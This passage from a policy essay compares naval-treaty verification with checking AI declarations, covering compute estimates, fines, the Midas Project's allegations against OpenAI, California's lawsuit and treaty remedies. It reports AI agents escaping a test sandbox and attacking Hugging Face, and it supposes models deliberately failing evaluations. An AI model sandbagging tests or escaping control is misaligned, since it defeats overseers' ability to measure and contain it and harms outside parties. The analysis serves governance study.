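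Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a third approach, in which a trusted group sees much more than the public does. It probably works best when all parties trust the same evaluator. Beijing would have little reason to trust a Californian non-profit invited in by an American company, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese equivalent.

### Where models are harder to check than ships

A ship is a single large object, so a navy can get rid of it for good by scrapping it. But a developer can copy a model as quickly as any other file, so deleting one copy in front of inspectors doesn't prove that no others exist. Copies can also spread without the developer's consent. Lamberth and Scharre mention Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked onto the internet forum 4chan in 2023.

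A model can also change quickly after an inspection. Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could update its software once the inspectors had left, which is far easier than building another missile. One partial remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. Mittelsteadt proposed using hashes to check that a weapon's software was still the version inspectors had approved. Applied to a language model, a hash could have shown at once that the Llama 4 version on the LMArena leaderboard was not the one Meta released. But a hash can't show whether a change was harmless, and most developers change their models often.

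An inspector also cannot work out training compute from the size of the finished model. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The inspector can count the parameters exactly, but the file is the same size whether the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens or on 30 trillion, which would take twice the compute. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would therefore report the true number of parameters and falsify the number of tokens, much as Germany gave the true length and beam of its battleships and falsified the draught.

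Inspectors also have to look for smaller and smaller amounts of computing. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a task that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after two and a half years. Rates for other kinds of AI may differ, but the direction is the same. This differs from the naval case, because a naval architect in 1936 could not build a 35,000-ton battleship's fighting power into a ship of 3,500 tons.

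This weakens plans that depend on watching only the largest clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal which assumed that developers could safely publish better training methods because governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. If strong models need much less computing than outsiders had believed, some unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that any check could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of computing or ability. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defences.

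### Where models are easier to check

Interwar navies could get their steel from many mills, and a shipyard looked much the same whether it was building a legal or an illegal cruiser. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from a few companies that depend on a few suppliers of manufacturing equipment. A government that tracks the chips from the factory can learn roughly how much computing a rival could have, which helps with the hardest of the four points, finding undeclared data centres. A few missing chips would not matter much, because large-scale training needs thousands. But this advantage may shrink as China and other countries build their own chip industries.

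AI work also leaves better records than shipbuilding did. Nobody could rebuild Bismarck to check its weight at each stage, but an inspector with saved copies of a model can repeat part of its training. Evaluations are easier to repeat too, and several teams can run the same test on identical copies at once. The German navy mainly had to make one false draught agree with one false tonnage, but a developer that falsifies a log has to make it agree with the saved copies, the power readings and the number of chips.

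Large training projects involve many people, any of whom might report a false declaration. If each of 100 people who know about it has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

With ten people, it falls to 18 per cent. A developer could keep the number small by letting most staff see only part of the work, as Japan did with the drawings for Yamato. Automation may have the same effect. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and as AI systems take over more of the work at such companies, fewer people may know enough to notice a false declaration.

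## What would follow if an AI declaration were shown to be false?

A regulator can fine an AI company for a false declaration or take it to court, whereas no interwar power could fine another. So far this difference has had little effect. The fines in American state law are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies they cover, and by early December 2026 no regulator was known to have imposed one for a false or missing AI report. A state that misreported under an international agreement would face only the consequences other states were willing to impose, and those states would have many of the same reasons to stay silent that Britain had in the 1930s.

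### What a false declaration could cost a company

The last column of this table assumes that a leading developer has an annual revenue of $20 billion, a cautious round figure for 2026.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 3% ($600 million) |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
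| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005 to 0.015% |

The EU can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, for example by giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information or by refusing to let it test a model. But the Commission has had this power only since August 2026, which is hardly long enough to finish a case.

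California scales its fine to the severity of the violation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*), up to $1 million. The law's heavier duties begin at $500 million of annual revenue, so a single fine for breaching them cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

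A false declaration could easily be worth more than a $1 million fine. If a misleading test result let a developer release a model one day earlier, and that model brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, the extra day would be worth about $5.5 million. The developer would still gain by lying even if the fine were certain. If the EU had a one in ten chance of discovering the lie and imposing its maximum fine, the expected cost would be $60 million, or about 11 days of the model's sales. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though a company caught lying could also lose customers and investors.

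None of these fines is much use against an honest mistake. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a model deliberately fails part of a careful test and its developer reports the low score, the declaration is false, but the developer has probably done nothing punishable. This is fair to the developer, but the public still has a wrong figure. A duty to correct it promptly would do more good than a fine.

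### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors the AI industry, twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in 2026. Both accusations relied on the rule that a large developer must follow its published safety framework.

The February accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, but the Midas Project found no sign of them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed that this model lacked that ability, based on indirect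 tests and its experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule along with the model, so it was not hiding anything. Still, the company had written the rule, interpreted it and run the tests itself. The American navy also interpreted a rule loosely in its own favour when it converted Lexington and Saratoga, but it had negotiated that rule with four other powers.

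The September accusation was simpler. In May the company had published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which provides for risk tiers in four areas:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI had promised to place each new model in a tier from one to three in every area. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged at least three breaches of the law over the year. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

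Anyone can check this second accusation by looking for the tiers in the reports. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI failed to make a declaration it had promised, which is easier to prove than a false declaration. OpenAI could still argue that its other assessments were equivalent.

Neither accusation has led to a known fine. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors often say nothing at that stage, so the office's silence does not show whether it thought the claim was weak.

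### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. It also accuses the company of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. The second accusation is closer to misreporting, but it concerns general assurances about safety rather than a compute figure or a test score.

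According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The comparison needs some care because, as Rijo points out in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (2026), the state's press release describes "cyber incidents" while the complaint counts losses of control, only some of which it describes as attacks on outsiders. The state has not yet proved any of its allegations.

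OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by making it harder for competitors to catch up.

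The gap in SB 53 may explain why California relied on two older laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the unfair competition law, it can seek $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person a business misled as a violation, and a million people would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order that delayed training runs might hurt a rich developer more than the fine.

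Other states besides California are willing to act. Florida had already sued OpenAI, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of 15 states has demanded information about the July attack. These states could act without an AI law because ordinary consumer law already prohibits deceptive claims about a product.

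The investigation also shows that domestic law can give an inspector the power to compel disclosure. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a legally binding demand for information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a company can delay even a regulator, but the regulator can ask a judge to order the company to hand over the rest, an option Britain did not have for obtaining Italy's drawings of Gorizia.

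### When could a government block a model?

A fine leaves a dangerous model in use. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would let the US government stop a model from being released or used, but only in narrow circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the conditions:

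- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court. The court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public.

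A false declaration would not meet this standard by itself. A developer could conceal half its training compute without creating a danger that a court would call imminent. The government would also need good evidence about the model to prove the danger, and a developer that falsified its test results would have removed some of it. The draft requires evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, which would help if they had seen accurate results.

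Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft would have the court consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. The draft would also override SB 53 and the RAISE Act and prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

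There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who could block any model at will might use that power to punish a company for its politics. Hashim thinks Anthropic's own treatment by the Trump administration shaped the draft. But a court could guard against political abuse without such a high threshold. For example, a judge who saw strong evidence of a false declaration could suspend the model for a few weeks while evaluators repeated the tests.

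Anthropic defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic later conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Why states might keep quiet

Suppose several states had agreed to limit training runs and one discovered that another had understated its compute. No court could punish the offender. The state that discovered the breach would have to decide whether to accuse the offender, and the reasons Britain kept quiet in the 1930s could easily apply again.

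An accusation can expose the source of its evidence. If Britain had publicly quoted one of Japan's deciphered telegrams, Japan would probably have changed its codes. An AI developer might let only ten people know how many tokens a model was trained on. If a foreign government announced the true number, the developer would have only ten people to investigate. The government could withhold the number to protect its source, but other states would then have to take its word that the declaration was false.

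Rivals may also decide that preserving the agreement matters more than challenging the breach. A state that understates one training run by 15 per cent may still be keeping its other runs within the limit and admitting inspectors to most of its data centres. If an accusation drove it out of the agreement, its rivals would lose both the inspections and the limit. Britain reasoned in much the same way about Germany's battleships.

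Governments also need each other's help with other matters, as Britain needed Italy's in 1936. A government today might want the violator to supply minerals, lower a tariff or help stop a cyberattack by escaped AI agents.

An agreement that depended on accusations would therefore probably leave many breaches unanswered. Negotiators could write some remedies into it before anyone was accused, but even that would need favourable politics. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think such agreements need a rare combination of mutual trust and mutual vulnerability.

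### Agreed margins of error

An agreement could state how far a measured figure may exceed a limit before it counts as a breach. This would avoid disputes over small differences like the 3 per cent excess on Italy's Trento-class cruisers. An excess beyond the stated margin would be a breach whatever the developer intended.

The width of the margin matters a great deal. Suppose that inspectors' estimates of a developer's compute are typically off by about 10 per cent in either direction (a standard deviation of 10 per cent):

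| Margin | Chance of wrongly flagging a developer exactly at the limit | Chance of catching one 20 per cent over it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 16% | 84% |
| 20 per cent | 2% | 50% |

The main objection to allowing a margin is that developers would treat it as a higher limit. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations and a margin of 20 per cent, a cautious cheat would aim for just under 1.2 × 10²⁵. The same margin would have excused most of the warships that Germany, Italy and Japan built too heavy. Negotiators could compensate by lowering the limit to about 8.3 × 10²⁴, so that the limit plus the margin came to 10²⁵. A margin would not help with a model that deliberately failed an evaluation, because nobody would know how far the result understated its capability.

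### Treating a refusal as grounds for action

An AI agreement could let other states act whenever a state failed to answer a question by a deadline, much as Britain and the United States did when Japan stayed silent in 1938. The other states would not have to prove a breach or reveal their sources.

However, honest states may refuse too, to protect their secrets. Suppose that one state in five is cheating, that cheats refuse to answer 90 per cent of the time and that honest states refuse 30 per cent of the time. The chance that a state which refuses is cheating is then

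(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

The refusal has doubled the suspicion, but the state is still more likely to be honest than not. That might justify a closer look at its chip imports, and perhaps a delay in selling it more chips, but hardly a severe punishment. Penalizing silence would also encourage cheats to send a false answer, as Germany did. Inspectors could reduce both problems by accepting a limited test that revealed only whether the state passed or failed.

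The EU already applies a version of this remedy when it fines companies for refusing access to a model. The refusal itself is illegal, so the EU does not need to infer that the company is hiding something.

### Responses fixed in advance

An AI agreement could specify responses between a protest and the use of force. The Allies had none when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles. A state that exceeded a limit might first have to explain the excess within two weeks, then have to admit extra inspectors, and finally lose access to imported chips until it complied. Small breaches would get small responses, and governments would not have to design a punishment during a crisis.

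If states had limited AI because the models might escape control, responding to a false declaration with an escalator clause like those in the naval treaties would increase the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. Cutting off the violator's supply of chips would avoid this, but it would work only against a state that could not make enough of its own.

The strongest objection is that governments might not carry out the promised response, just as the Allies became unwilling to occupy German territory. A government whose companies sell chips to the violator would have a reason to call the breach minor. Iklé warned that a violator may expect to withstand the response, and this also applies to a written list of penalties.

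An agreement could make inaction harder if the response began automatically unless most members voted to stop it. This would leave members less room for judgement, which would matter if the inspectors had miscalculated and there had been no breach.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

Some treaties let a member demand an inspection of another member it suspects. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari warn in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have tended not to use this right when a great power protected the suspect. Their paper for the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University, draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties.

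One proposal is for an international body that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would have to accuse another, so a state could keep its sources secret and stay on good terms with the suspect. The body's findings would also be harder to dismiss as political. In a database of treaties, those among many states used inspectors from international institutions about ten times as often as those between two. An agreement between only the United States and China might therefore end up with each side inspecting the other, which would bring back some of these political problems.

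The hardest part would be setting the triggers. If the body checked 500 data centres every week and one check in a hundred raised a false alarm, it would have to investigate about 260 false alarms a year. Raising the trigger to reduce the rate to one in a thousand would cut this to 26, but a careful cheat could then hide a larger training run. The body would need good engineers to tell false alarms from real violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

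Inspectors would also have to judge whether a model was dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical weapons inspectors usually need only establish whether a banned nerve agent is present. The rules for judging models would need constant revision as the models changed. Once inspectors had reported a breach, the member governments would still have to decide how to respond.
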